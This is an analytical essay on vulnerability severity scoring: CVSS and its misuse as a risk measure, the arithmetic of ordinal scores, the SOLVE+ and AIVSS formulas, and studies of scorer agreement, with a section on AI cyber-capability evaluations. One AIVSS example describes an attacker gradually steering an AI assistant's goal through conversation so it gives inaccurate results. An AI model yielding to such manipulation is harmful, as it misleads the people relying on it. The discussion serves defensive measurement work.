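In June 2019, FIRST revised its CVSS documents to say explicitly that CVSS measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". It had heard concerns that people were using the base score where they needed a full risk assessment, which the documents say must also consider factors such as threat and exposure. The revision came two months after CISA issued the directive and almost 12 years after the card industry adopted CVSS.

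FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) introduced labels that show which metrics went into a score. CVSS-B means base metrics only, and CVSS-BTE means base, threat and environmental metrics. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, adding the threat and environmental metrics moves the result from worst-case severity toward an estimate of risk.

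### Why a free number invites misuse

A security team choosing what to repair wants to know the risk of each flaw, but nobody can publish that because it differs from one organization to the next. The base score is free, comes from a trusted source and exists for almost every publicly known flaw. Manion joked in his slides that people looked for free, reliable information about risk, found severity "With numbers!" and decided it was close enough. In a later interview, TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, he warned against accepting "free base score candy".

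Adding the missing information takes work, as Mayuresh Dani, a threat research manager at the security company Qualys, says in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed*. An organization needs a database of its own equipment to fill in the environmental metrics, and intelligence about attackers to fill in the threat metrics. Dani expects organizations without the staff for this to fall back on the supplier's score. Spending ten minutes on each of 10,000 scan findings would take an analyst nearly 1,700 hours, or more than nine months of full-time work. A team that does none of this work still gets a complete score, because version 4.0 fills the gaps with default values.

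The base score also appeals to rule-makers because it is easy to audit. An auditor can check a scan report against a limit of 4.0 without knowing anything about the merchant's business, and a second auditor with the same report will reach the same answer. Under a rule based on risk, the auditor would have to judge the merchant's own estimates of attackers and losses. A merchant who wanted to avoid expensive repairs would have an incentive to make those estimates low.

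People start to dispute a score once money or compliance depends on it. Manion told TechTarget that it was "madness" to nudge a score across the line between High and Critical because a compliance rule treats the two differently. The SecurityWeek column describes the opposite pressure, on researchers to exaggerate the severity of the flaws they find, because more severe flaws often earn them larger rewards.

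### The case that users are to blame

CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* collects the views of several people who have worked on or with CVSS and who argue that the score works well for its intended purpose and blame its misuse. Sasha Romanosky, a Rand Corporation researcher who helped create CVSS, said the original aim was to list the features of a flaw that allow an attack, along with its consequences. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco attributed most complaints to people who don't understand what CVSS was designed for and treat it as a complete solution. Pete Allor of Red Hat blamed "blind faith". He said analysts at the National Vulnerability Database assume the worst because they have limited information about each flaw, and regulators and auditors then apply the resulting score to everyone.

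Romanosky also conceded that the vulnerabilities with the highest scores were not always the ones under attack. He and others developed a separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), to estimate the probability of exploitation. In their view, a risk assessment should combine severity with information from other tools. Gamblin said he had yet to see a successful vulnerability program that left out the base score.

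This is a convincing defense of the score itself, because using a measure of severity for another purpose does not make it defective. A team assessing the gateway needs to know that the flaw gives an intruder complete control, and the base score summarizes that fairly well.

But the designers of CVSS also relied on users to adjust the base score. Manion agreed that the documentation did not claim to measure risk, though he objected that the score starts high and in practice "Nobody takes it lower". After so many years, the designers could foresee that many users would skip the adjustment. The version 4.0 labels respond to that problem and should reduce misunderstanding. They can't supply the missing information about threats and systems, so a busy organization may read the label correctly and still use the base score.

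### From a capability score to a forecast of harm

AI cyber evaluations invite a similar mistake. An evaluator reports that a model can solve expert hacking tasks, and readers conclude that cyberattacks will do more harm. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The model solves tasks that normally require an expert.
2. Attackers can get the model and use it for attacks.
3. Those attackers cannot do the same things without it.
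4. Defenders will not adapt enough to cancel the attackers' gains.

If all four are true, harm should rise. A capability score directly supports only the first.

There is strong evidence that models solve expert tasks, such as AISI's 73% success rate for Claude Mythos Preview. In testimony for a hearing on AI, Meserole (2026) cited evaluations showing that leading AI agents can carry out complex cybersecurity tasks on their own, including finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. An evaluator's tasks still differ somewhat from a real operation, where the target may have staff watching for intruders.

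Whether attackers can get a model depends on how the developer releases it. The model has the same underlying ability whether the developer shares it with fifty vetted security companies or lets anyone download it, just as a vulnerability has the same severity on the laboratory computer and the gateway. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts that malicious actors will soon have models that can find unknown vulnerabilities. AISI's finding that an open-weight model had matched leading closed models from four months earlier supports this prediction. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert study from the US National Academies, concludes that limits on access may gain time but are unlikely to last.

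The third premise concerns uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it. A military hacking unit that already employs experts gains less from an expert-level model than a novice criminal does. Nadya Bliss, a co-author of the National Academies study, said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that sophisticated attacks used to require sophisticated attackers and no longer do. Measuring uplift directly requires comparing what people achieve with and without the model, which a test of the model working alone doesn't do.

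The argument would also hold with a weaker premise. A model that teaches skilled attackers nothing can still help them by letting them attack fifty targets in the time that one used to take. So a finding that models make experts little more skilled would not show that the harm experts cause will stay the same.

The fourth premise, about defenders, is the most disputed. The National Academies study predicts that attackers will benefit more in the near term, because AI can speed up finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people more easily than it can defense. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything. In the longer term, according to the study, defenders could gain the advantage, because they can see their own systems and could use AI to test and repair them continuously.

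Other expert opinion is similarly mixed. In a survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, more than 80% of experts thought AI would very likely improve every defensive capability they were asked about, while 57% said it was helping attackers more in the near term. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and the balance between attack and defense, says the net advantage is "not predetermined" and will vary from tool to tool. Capability scores cannot show whether these forecasts are correct.

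A model with the same capability score can raise or lower losses depending on what defenders do, as a made-up example shows. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year against a group of companies, 5% succeed, and each success costs $200,000, for a total loss of $10 million. A new model then allows them to make 3,000 attempts. If the success rate also rises to 8%, losses reach $48 million. If the companies use the same model to find and fix their flaws, and the success rate falls to 1%, losses drop to $6 million.

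### Capability as a proxy for risk

Some researchers recognize that capability and risk differ but still recommend that developers use a model's capability level as a proxy for its risk. This is part of a strategy called differential access, which aims to give defenders better access than attackers to AI with advanced cyber capabilities.

Their reason is practical, since to assess risk properly, a developer would need a detailed account of each kind of attack the model might enable. The developer would have to estimate how cheaply attackers could adopt the model, how attackers' resources compare with defenders', and how much harm could follow. Testing capability before release takes much less guesswork.

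The proposed scale would resemble the 0 to 6 one in the US and UK institutes' joint report on o1. Developers would test a model in several areas of skill and use its highest result, so a model at level 2 in one area and level 5 in another would count as level 5. Fewer people would have access to models at higher levels, with developers promoting the least capable models widely and reserving the most dangerous for a few carefully chosen defenders.

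Using capability as a proxy for risk is reasonable as a first screen. If a developer releases two models to the same customers with the same safeguards, the more capable one probably carries more risk of misuse. The proxy is much less reliable for comparing a closely guarded model with a freely downloadable one. The proposal partly accounts for this, since developers are also meant to adjust for how securely each group of defenders could use the model and how important their work is. CVSS users had similar instructions to adjust their initial scores, but many didn't.

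The National Academies study examined which metrics could track changes in AI-related cyber risk or in attackers' advantage over defenders. It reports that there is no widely accepted framework even for evaluating AI cyber capabilities and tracking them over time. AISI's levels and SOLVE are in regular use, but neither is a common standard, as CVSS is. The study adds that generative AI's behavior cannot be firmly guaranteed, which makes risk harder to assess and leaves policymakers unsure how strongly to respond.

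The National Academies study also draws a parallel with the early internet. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, organizations could easily measure and demonstrate what new technology did, while security was hard to quantify and often received less attention. Capability scores are easy to produce, so they could similarly draw attention away from evidence about access, attackers and defenses.

### Where flaws and models differ

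The comparison between vulnerability scoring and AI scoring has limits. A disclosed vulnerability is a specific defect in specific versions of a product, and an analyst can describe fairly completely what an attacker gains from it. The same AI model can write a deceptive email, search code for flaws or plan an operation, and the damage depends on what its user decides to do.

A model's abilities also change with the software around it. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that the real unit of cyber risk is increasingly the whole system, meaning the model, its scaffold, its tools and its freedom to act. A better scaffold can make a model more capable after an evaluator has tested it, whereas a vulnerability stays the same even if an analyst later corrects its score.

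A defender gains nothing from an unpatched flaw in a server, but a model that can find the flaw may help the supplier write a patch as well as help an attacker break in. A high capability score is good evidence of both abilities. A more severe vulnerability means higher risk if everything else stays the same, whereas a more capable model could reduce the total risk if defenders get it first and act on what it finds.

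The largest difference for measurement is the number of cases. Security researchers have records of many thousands of vulnerabilities and know that attackers used some of them, so they can check whether high-scoring flaws were attacked more often than low-scoring ones. The records are incomplete because some attacks go unnoticed, but researchers can still use them to identify a score that predicts badly.

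Vulnerability researchers could test whether severity worked as a measure of risk by looking at what attackers did. There is far less evidence for testing whether AI capability works as one. Only a small number of models are near the frontier at any time, and there is no comparable public record of which model attackers used in each incident and what harm followed. One model's effect on risk is also hard to separate from the effects of others. If several equally capable models are already free to download, one more may add little risk, however high its score.

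## What arithmetic an ordinal score allows

Security teams often average the severity scores of all the flaws on a server, add them up to compare two departments, or multiply each score by the probability of an attack to try to measure risk. Some of the results depend on how the scale's designers happened to space its numbers. AI evaluators have the same problem when they combine the difficulty scores of several tasks.

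### Four kinds of scale

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification of scales in 1946. The table lists his four kinds of scale, with examples for the first three from Colorado State University lecture slides.

| Scale | What the values convey | Example | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Membership of a category | Blood types | Count the members of each category |
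| Ordinal | Order | Low, middle and high income | Also rank, find the median, and count how many exceed a limit |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Temperature in Fahrenheit | Also compare differences and calculate averages |
| Ratio | All of these, measured from a true zero | Money | Also multiply and divide, and call one amount twice another |

Stevens's test for a calculation is to replace the values with others that convey the same information and see whether the conclusion still holds. For example, 80°F looks twice as hot as 40°F, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 26.7° and 4.4°, and the first looks six times as hot. Neither ratio means anything, because both scales put zero at an arbitrary point. But if one month was warmer on average than another in Fahrenheit, it was also warmer in Celsius.

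Ordinal scores convey only order, so any other numbers that keep the order would work as well. Suppose one server has two flaws, scored 9.0 and 3.0, and another has two flaws that both score 5.5. The first server has the higher average, 6.0 against 5.5. If the scale's designers had used 6.5 instead of 5.5 for that level of severity, the flaws would stay in the same order, but the second server would have the higher average. The first server has the worst flaw with either number.

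CVSS scores are ordinal at best. A flaw that scores 9.8 should be more severe than one that scores 8.8, but nobody has shown that the gap between them equals the gap between 5.0 and 4.0. Stevens accepted that researchers often get useful results from averaging ordinal numbers. Averaging does little harm when the gaps are roughly equal or the averages are far apart, but CVSS users cannot check whether the gaps are equal.

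### The objection to the CVSS formula

In a December 2018 paper, *Towards Improving CVSS*, Jonathan Spring, Art Manion and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected to the arithmetic in the CVSS formula. The same five people restated the argument in 2021, and Mell and colleagues summarize that version. The answers to the CVSS questions are ordered categories, such as Network, Adjacent, Local and Physical. The formula replaces them with numbers and calculates as though those numbers were on a ratio scale, which the critics said leads to claims like "faster + fastest = 6". The specification doesn't justify treating the categories this way.

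Scoring with numbers also sets exchange rates between things that have no common unit, such as the attacker's location and the complexity of the attack. These rates can determine which of two flaws ranks as more severe. Under the CVSS version 3.1 formula, the 9.8 server flaw would score 8.1 if its attack complexity were High instead of Low. If the attacker needed local access instead, it would score 8.4, so CVSS ranks the local flaw as more severe.

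That ranking depends on Local's value of 0.55. If the value were 0.40, Local would still fall between Adjacent (0.62) and Physical (0.2), so the four categories would keep their order, but the local flaw would score 7.8 and rank below the complex one. The specification doesn't give reasons to consider the local flaw worse, though experts may well have good ones.

*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) argues that numbers are more useful when people have data for their decisions and agree on how to measure, and that vulnerability management does not yet meet either condition. The paper proposes an alternative to CVSS that uses words for both its inputs and its results.

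Their paper also shows how easily even specialists can misread the scores. They treat the formula's "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points as a margin of error and conclude that a score of 8.9 is 60% High and 40% Critical. Mell and colleagues, who included Spring, explicitly ruled out that reading the following year.

### Multiplying severity by probability

EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. Multiplying that probability by the loss in dollars from exploitation gives an expected loss, but the developers of EPSS reject multiplying it by a CVSS score to calculate risk. CVSS scores are ordinal, so a vulnerability scored 8.0 is more severe than one scored 4.0 but not twice as severe, whereas a loss of $2 million is twice a loss of $1 million.

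Suppose flaw A has a severity of 9.0 and a 10% probability of exploitation, while flaw B has a severity of 5.0 and a 20% probability. Multiplying severity by probability gives 0.9 for A and 1.0 for B, so B ranks first. If the scale's designers had given B's level of severity the number 4.0, its product would be 0.8 and A would rank first, although nothing about either flaw would have changed. Losses measured in money don't have this problem, because converting them from dollars to euros multiplies them all by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

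The product also counts the ease of an attack twice. The base score already includes an exploitability sub-score, and attackers are presumably more likely to use flaws that are easy to exploit.

A team can still use severity and probability together. If one flaw is higher than another on both, it comes first. If one is more severe and the other is more likely to be attacked, someone has to decide how much extra probability makes up for a given drop in severity. A team that multiplies the two numbers makes that decision without noticing.

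### Testing the ranking against expert opinion

Many security teams need only a ranking, and a formula with unjustified arithmetic can still put flaws in a sensible order. Mell and colleagues tested whether the CVSS version 3.1 formula does so. Spring, who had led the 2018 critique, was the second author and one of the twelve experts who took part, all of whom belonged to the group that maintains CVSS.

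The researchers chose the 66 vectors that appeared most often in the National Vulnerability Database in January 2021. These covered 90% of the entries with a version 3.1 score. A program showed each expert two vectors at a time, and the expert rated the first as much less severe, less severe, equal, more severe or much more severe. The researchers asked the experts to rely on their own opinions instead of the scores they knew.

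With 66 vectors there are 2,145 pairs, too many to judge one by one. The program therefore built a sorted list by having the experts compare each new vector with one near the middle of the list, then with one in the upper or lower half, and so on until it found the right place. The experts took 3.5 hours on average.

On average, two experts disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs, including cases where only one of them judged the two vectors equal. They ranked the vectors in opposite orders on 14.4% of pairs. One expert initially disagreed with the rest on 82.1% of pairs but turned out to have entered every rating backwards, so the researchers reversed those answers. Another finished in 43 minutes and offered to repeat the exercise. The second set of answers differed from the first on 27.9% of pairs, so some of the disagreement between experts may come from individual experts judging inconsistently.

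The researchers combined the twelve lists by a vote on each pair of vectors, giving priority to the pairs on which the experts agreed most. They replaced every two opposing votes with one vote for equality. This produced 16 groups of vectors ranked by severity, with all the vectors in a group counted as equally severe.

They then looked for scores that kept this order and were as close as possible to the real CVSS scores. For example, the 12 vectors in the largest group all had to get the same score. The program started with the median of their CVSS scores and changed it only if it would have put the group out of order.

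The CVSS scores differed by an average of 0.13 points from the nearest set of scores that fitted the experts' judgements. In the set chosen instead to minimise the largest difference, no score was more than 0.40 points from its CVSS score. All but one of the 66 vectors fell in the same severity band under CVSS and the experts' ordering. The exception, an attack from an adjacent network that required high privileges, scored 6.8 (Medium) under CVSS and 7.2 (High) under the experts' ordering.

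Mell and colleagues agree with the 2018 critics that the formula's arithmetic is invalid in most cases. They argue that it is still acceptable if people use the scores only to rank vulnerabilities, which is what most organizations want. A team can then check only whether the resulting order matches expert opinion.

This is a good answer to the objection about ranking, at least for the common vectors, but it doesn't justify averaging or multiplying scores. The experts gave an order and a rough indication of which gaps were large, and many sets of scores would have fitted those judgements. The researchers picked the set closest to CVSS, so the small distance isn't evidence that the gaps between CVSS scores are right. The 0.13 figure is itself an average of differences on an ordinal scale. It usefully describes how closely the two sets of scores match, but it doesn't correspond to any fixed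 amount of severity.

The experts also worked with CVSS regularly, so they may have found it hard to set aside scores they knew. The researchers did not test the other 2,430 vectors that score above zero, which account for the remaining 10% of entries.

The experiment also used no information about attacks or losses. If the twelve experts all overrated a type of flaw that attackers ignore, a formula that overrated it the same way would do well in this test.

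### Ordering first in version 4.0

FIRST took a different approach for version 4.0. Experts put groups of vectors in order of severity, and the designers then assigned scores to the ordered groups instead of fitting an equation to a sample of vectors. Version 4.0 has about 15 million possible vectors once the threat and environmental metrics are included, which is too many to compare individually, so the designers sorted them into 270 sets, each containing vectors of broadly similar severity.

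Experts compared vectors representing the different sets, and the designers calculated a ranking of all 270 sets from these comparisons. Experts then chose the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical in this ranking so that the labels would mean roughly what they had meant in version 3. Finally, the designers spread the sets in each band across that band's scores. The High band, for instance, has only the 20 scores from 7.0 to 8.9. The whole scale has 100 scores above zero, so many of the 270 sets have to share a score.

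This method avoids most of the 2018 objection. The experts judge whole combinations, so nobody has to decide what number to assign to "Adjacent" or how to multiply it by "High complexity". The scores are explicitly labels for positions in a ranking.

The calculator still does some arithmetic, because vectors within a set can differ slightly in severity and the designers wanted any change in an answer to be able to change the score. For each of several groups of metrics, it counts how many steps a vector lies below the most severe vector in its set and calculates a corresponding share of the gap to the next set down. It then lowers the score by the average of these amounts. This is again arithmetic on ordinal numbers, but FIRST intended the adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking.

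An average CVSS score is a poor measure of progress because it can change with the scoring version. The server flaw that scores 9.8 in version 3.1 scores 9.3 in version 4.0, so a company that switched versions could see its average severity fall without having fixed anything.

### Adding up the steps of an attack

Irregular's SOLVE+ has to do more than rank single tasks, because it combines scores for separate skills and steps into a total for a whole attack. For each step, Irregular uses the following formula, where c₁ to c₅ are the scores for the five capabilities other than planning:

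Step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

Here e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses the exponential. A capability that a step doesn't need scores 0, and e⁰ is 1. When a step needs only one capability, subtracting 4 cancels the 1s from the others, so the step gets exactly that capability's score.

Irregular gives the example of a step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1 and 6.7. The three unused capabilities add 1 each, and subtracting 4 leaves 25.8, whose logarithm gives the step a score of 3.2. If both capabilities score 3.0, the same calculation gives 39.2 before the logarithm and a score of 3.7. The harder skill largely determines the result, and the other raises it a little.

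The formula makes sense if each extra point multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7, and Irregular describes a point as a "semi-exponential increase in difficulty". Decibels work in a similar way: two machines that each produce 60 decibels produce 63 together rather than 120, because the scale is logarithmic and the calculation adds the underlying sound energy. Engineers can measure that energy independently, whereas Irregular's scorers assign difficulty by judgement, with the help of written descriptions.

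The scenario formula combines the step scores in the same way, then adds one-fifth of the score for planning:

SOLVE+ score = planning ÷ 5 + ln(sum of e^s for every step − (number of steps − 1))

In this formula, s is the score of a step. An invented comparison shows how much depends on the exponential assumption. For simplicity, both scenarios have a planning score of zero.

| Scenario | Step scores | Total |
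|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 5.5 and 5.5 | 6.2 |
| B with its steps relabelled | 5.0 and 5.0 | 5.7 |

With the original scores, B is harder than A. Changing 5.5 to 5.0 keeps B's steps below A's, so the order of the steps doesn't change, but B is now easier than A. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, nobody can say which scenario is harder.

Irregular could reply that its scores convey more than order, so an evaluator shouldn't relabel them. On a true logarithmic scale, the difference between 5.0 and 5.5 shows how much harder one step is than another. But then the multiplier also has to be right. If each point meant a tenfold increase instead of 2.7-fold, two steps of 5.5 would total 5.8, and B would rank below A without any relabelling.

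The written descriptions of the scores don't establish the multiplier. In Irregular's guide to scoring the breadth of a reconnaissance task, a score of 1 means one query to one source, such as a single scan of a known address. A score of 2 allows a few lookups, and a 3 involves several related sources. Most people would put these in the same order, but the descriptions give no reason to think that each is 2.7 times as hard as the one before. Evaluators could test this by timing experts on many tasks. If average times rose by a similar factor with each point, that would be good evidence for an exponential scale, although time is only one aspect of difficulty.

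SOLVE+ is also inconsistent with its own assumption at an earlier stage, where Irregular calculates each capability score as a weighted average of scores for narrower skills. Suppose a reconnaissance task scores 1, 1 and 8 on its three skills. With equal weights, the average is 3.3, which is Easy, while the exponential formula would give 8.0, which is Hard. Irregular's fixed weights may reduce the difference, but a weighted average can still hide one very hard requirement among several easy ones.

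### Reporting the steps separately

Irregular calls the scenario score "coarse by design" and publishes a step-by-step profile with it. The company considers the scores for individual capabilities far more informative than the total, and illustrates this with an example based on the hacking group APT29.

In that scenario, the attackers send malware disguised as a harmless document and quickly take whatever files they can reach. If the victim looks valuable, they install a quieter program hidden inside an image, make sure they can get back in, and steal passwords. They then use those passwords to enter a second computer and collect more files.

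Collecting and removing data from the first computer scores 3.0, and moving to the second scores 3.4. Nearly all the difficulty in both steps comes from the technical work, and very little from staying hidden. Collecting files from the second computer scores only 0.8, and most of that comes from the need to stay hidden.

Irregular divides the planning score by five, its "current best estimate" from its own data, so planning can add at most two points to the total. Here planning scores 4.2 and adds 0.84 points to the total of 5.4, and the ten steps together add about 4.6. The total is two points higher than the score of the hardest step. About 1.2 of those points come from adding up the steps and about 0.8 from planning.

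A reader who doubts the exponential assumption can ignore the total and look at the hardest steps. The profile of step scores also helps explain a model's failures. If a model fails at the move to the second computer, the evaluator knows which skill to examine, whereas a failure on "a scenario of difficulty 5.4" could have many causes. The step scores still combine several capabilities, but one kind of work dominates in the two hardest steps here, so the method of combining capabilities hardly matters there.

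Irregular also suggests using SOLVE+ to estimate uplift. The profile can be used to identify steps that a particular operator could not have completed unaided, which requires only that the scores be in the right order. Comparing how much two operators gain also requires the same untested assumption that a point represents the same amount anywhere on the scale. If a model takes a novice from 2 to 5 and a specialist from 6 to 9, both gain three points, but those gains may not be equal.

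### AIVSS and flaws in AI agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has built its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) directly on CVSS. AIVSS rates flaws in AI agents, which plan and take actions through external tools. It does not measure how well a model can attack other systems. The current version, 0.8, came out on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

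OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* describes an earlier version that reused the numbers from version 3 of CVSS. That version also multiplied together nine ratings specific to AI, such as data sensitivity and robustness, each between 0 and 1. A system rated 0.5 on all nine would get a product of only 0.002. A single rating of 0 would make the product 0, however bad the other eight ratings were.

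Version 0.8 replaces that product with a sum. OWASP reasons that an agent's freedom to act makes an ordinary flaw more dangerous. A flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database is already serious in a passive reporting tool. An autonomous agent with the same flaw might read the database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor.

The scorer begins with a CVSS version 4.0 score, then rates the agent on ten factors, including its autonomy, its tools, its memory and its ability to modify itself. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula uses their total to close part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

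Agentic addition = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + agentic addition) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial protections, and 0.67 for strong. By default, scorers use 0.97 for threat and 1 for mitigation.

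In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal through conversation, so that it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is 2.1 (Low). The factors total 6.5, so AIVSS adds 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, for a final score of 7.1 (High).

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are not interval data. It tells users not to average them and to treat scores in the same band as equal, so that 9.4 and 9.7 have the same priority. This advice is sound, and more explicit than the warnings that came with early versions of CVSS, but it covers only what users do with the final score. OWASP calculates that score by subtracting one ordinal number from 10, adding up ten others as if they were equally important, and multiplying the results. Spring and colleagues warned in 2021 that any adaptation of CVSS would inherit its deeper problems.

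With the formula's default multipliers, a factor total of 7.5 is enough to make every flaw High or Critical, even one with a CVSS score of 0.1. If all ten factors are at their maximum, no flaw can score below 9.7. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples have a factor total of at least 7.5, and the ten results bunch at the top of the scale.

| Severity band | Examples in this band by CVSS | Examples in this band by AIVSS |
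|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Critical | 3 | 7 |

A team that found all ten problems and followed OWASP's advice about bands would have seven tied for first priority. High scores are unsurprising here because OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, but the formula would similarly bunch the scores of minor flaws in any highly autonomous agent.

OWASP also says that when the agentic addition is much larger than the CVSS score, patching the flaw without restricting the agent "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". This follows from the formula, because the addition stays large as the CVSS score approaches zero. The claim is doubtful for real systems, since a patch that completely removes a flaw leaves nothing for the agent's autonomy to amplify. CVSS avoids this problem by scoring a flaw with no impact as zero, but the AIVSS equation has no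 equivalent rule.

The mitigation factor has an even larger effect. Strong protections reduce a score of 10.0 to 6.7, so no flaw behind them can rank above Medium. OWASP set the 0.67 multiplier by consensus and calls it provisional until organizations report how well their protections work. Until then, an assessor's choice between "partial" and "strong" can move a flaw from High to Medium without measured evidence that the risk has fallen by that much. OWASP is also developing a method based on the decision trees of Spring and colleagues, for use alongside AIVSS.

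## Whether different scorers agree

Two analysts who score the same vulnerability should reach the same result (inter-rater agreement), and so should one analyst who scores it twice, a year apart, with no new information (intra-rater agreement). FIRST intends CVSS scores to be the same no matter who assigns them.

Neither kind of agreement shows that a score is right. A team that gave every flaw 5.0 would agree perfectly, but its scores wouldn't help customers tell severe flaws from minor ones. People who learned from the same guide can also share the same mistake. Disagreement is more informative, because if one analyst rates a flaw 4.6 and another rates it 9.1, at least one of them is wrong, unless they had different systems in mind.

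Some agreement also comes from chance. Suppose 60% of analysts pick one of two answers and 40% pick the other. Two analysts chosen at random will then agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), only slightly more than the 50% expected if they each tossed a coin.

### Professionals scoring the same flaws

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 current CVSS users, who had used it for 6.5 years on average. Each participant scored four of eight security problems under version 3.1. Six of the eight were common types of vulnerability. The other two were weaknesses that help an attacker but do no damage alone, such as a server that reveals which version of its software it runs.

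The researchers focused on three metrics that experienced users had called difficult. Their results therefore show how far scorers can disagree about ordinary flaws, but probably overstate the disagreement across all eight metrics.

| Flaw | Metric | Participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome runs an attacker's code when it opens a malicious PDF | Attack vector | About 70% Network, 30% Local |
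| Adobe Acrobat does the same | Attack vector | About 60% Local, 40% Network |
| A banking app fails to check a server's identity | Attack vector | About 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent |
| A website runs an attacker's code when the victim clicks a crafted link | User interaction | 76% Required |
| A website runs an attacker's stored code when the victim visits a page | User interaction | 58% Required |
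| Five of the six vulnerabilities | Scope | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed |

People disagreed about the PDF flaws because the file usually arrives over a network, but the faulty code is in a program on the victim's computer. FIRST's published examples rate the attack vector as Network for Chrome and Local for Acrobat. The researchers' agreement statistic for scope was below 0.1 for all five flaws, on a scale where random answers score close to 0 and complete agreement scores 1. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." FIRST dropped the scope metric in version 4.0.

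These choices can change a flaw's severity band. The next table applies the version 3.1 formula to the Chrome flaw, keeping FIRST's answers for the other six metrics.

| Attack vector | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 8.8 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |
| Local | 7.8 (High) | 8.6 (High) |

Some participants worked backwards from the score they wanted. One thought the server that reveals its version should be rated Low and got that rating by stating that an attacker would need physical access.

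Participants who had used CVSS for more years were no more accurate, judged against FIRST's examples. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but 30% of the sample had never read them. Wunder and colleagues conclude that unclear metrics cause more of the inconsistency than scorers' backgrounds do. The results plainly show that some metrics are unclear, but the evidence about backgrounds is weaker because the researchers judged each person's accuracy on only five answers.

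Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original four problems, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. 27 went up and 24 went down, so the group had not become stricter or more lenient overall. The researchers chose these problems because they seemed likely to produce inconsistent answers, so the rate for a typical flaw may be lower.

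According to the paper's introduction, 85% of participants found CVSS inconsistent, yet 80% found it useful. In the detailed results, an overwhelming majority agreed that scores differ depending on who calculates them, but only about half thought CVSS was too inconsistent. One participant liked the questions in CVSS but disliked the scoring.

### Students and professionals against the experts

In *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020) chose 30 flaws at random, rather than seeking out contentious ones, from the 100 that FIRST's experts had used to define CVSS version 3. They gave 73 people an introductory seminar and then 90 minutes to score all 30 from short written descriptions. The participants were 35 computer science students without security training, 19 security students and 19 security professionals. The researchers counted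 any answer that differed from the experts' as an error. They left out the scope metric because even the designers of CVSS had difficulty identifying its correct value.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018), gives the error rates. Attack complexity has only two answers, and the untrained students chose the wrong one 47% of the time, compared with 35% for both the security students and the professionals. On user interaction, which also has two answers, both groups of students were wrong 45% of the time and the professionals 28%. The professionals were not significantly more accurate than the security students on any other metric.

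Most errors on the metrics with more than two answers were off by a single step, such as Low instead of High. Allodi and colleagues found that the resulting severity scores were only slightly off overall. This suggests little bias, but overestimates and underestimates can cancel out across a group even when individual scores are noticeably wrong.

An "error" in this experiment means a disagreement with FIRST's experts, who could be wrong themselves. They also disagree with each other, as the ranking exercise by Mell and colleagues showed.

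### Who scores a published vulnerability

The participants in these experiments all had the same information. In practice, some scorers know the software well and others have only a short description. The organization that registers a CVE, often the product's supplier, can provide a score. If it doesn't, CISA may add one. The CVE Program authorizes CISA to add information to other organizations' records.

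The curl project and CISA disagreed sharply about a vulnerability in curl, free data-transfer software that its developers estimate has more than 20 billion installations. The developers register their own CVEs and rate them Low, Medium, High or Critical, but refuse to use CVSS. In *CVSS is dead to us*, project leader Daniel Stenberg (2025) describes the case of CVE-2024-11053. The curl security team rated it Low because an attack required unusual circumstances. CISA then added a CVSS score of 9.1 (Critical), and news sites began to report a critical flaw in curl. Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to at most 5.3, which he had managed to get from a CVSS calculator. CISA changed it to 3.4 within 90 minutes, without explanation.

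Stenberg blames a process in which analysts score thousands of products they cannot know well. He also argues that no single score suits a component that runs in many different systems. A member of the CVSS group commented under the article that the group was discussing how suppliers could publish separate scores for different platforms.

The curl team's rating is hard for outsiders to check because it has no vector string showing the judgements behind it. The project also based its rewards for reporting flaws on these ratings, which gave it a financial reason to prefer low ones. There is no sign that this affected the rating in this case, and CISA's final score agreed with it.

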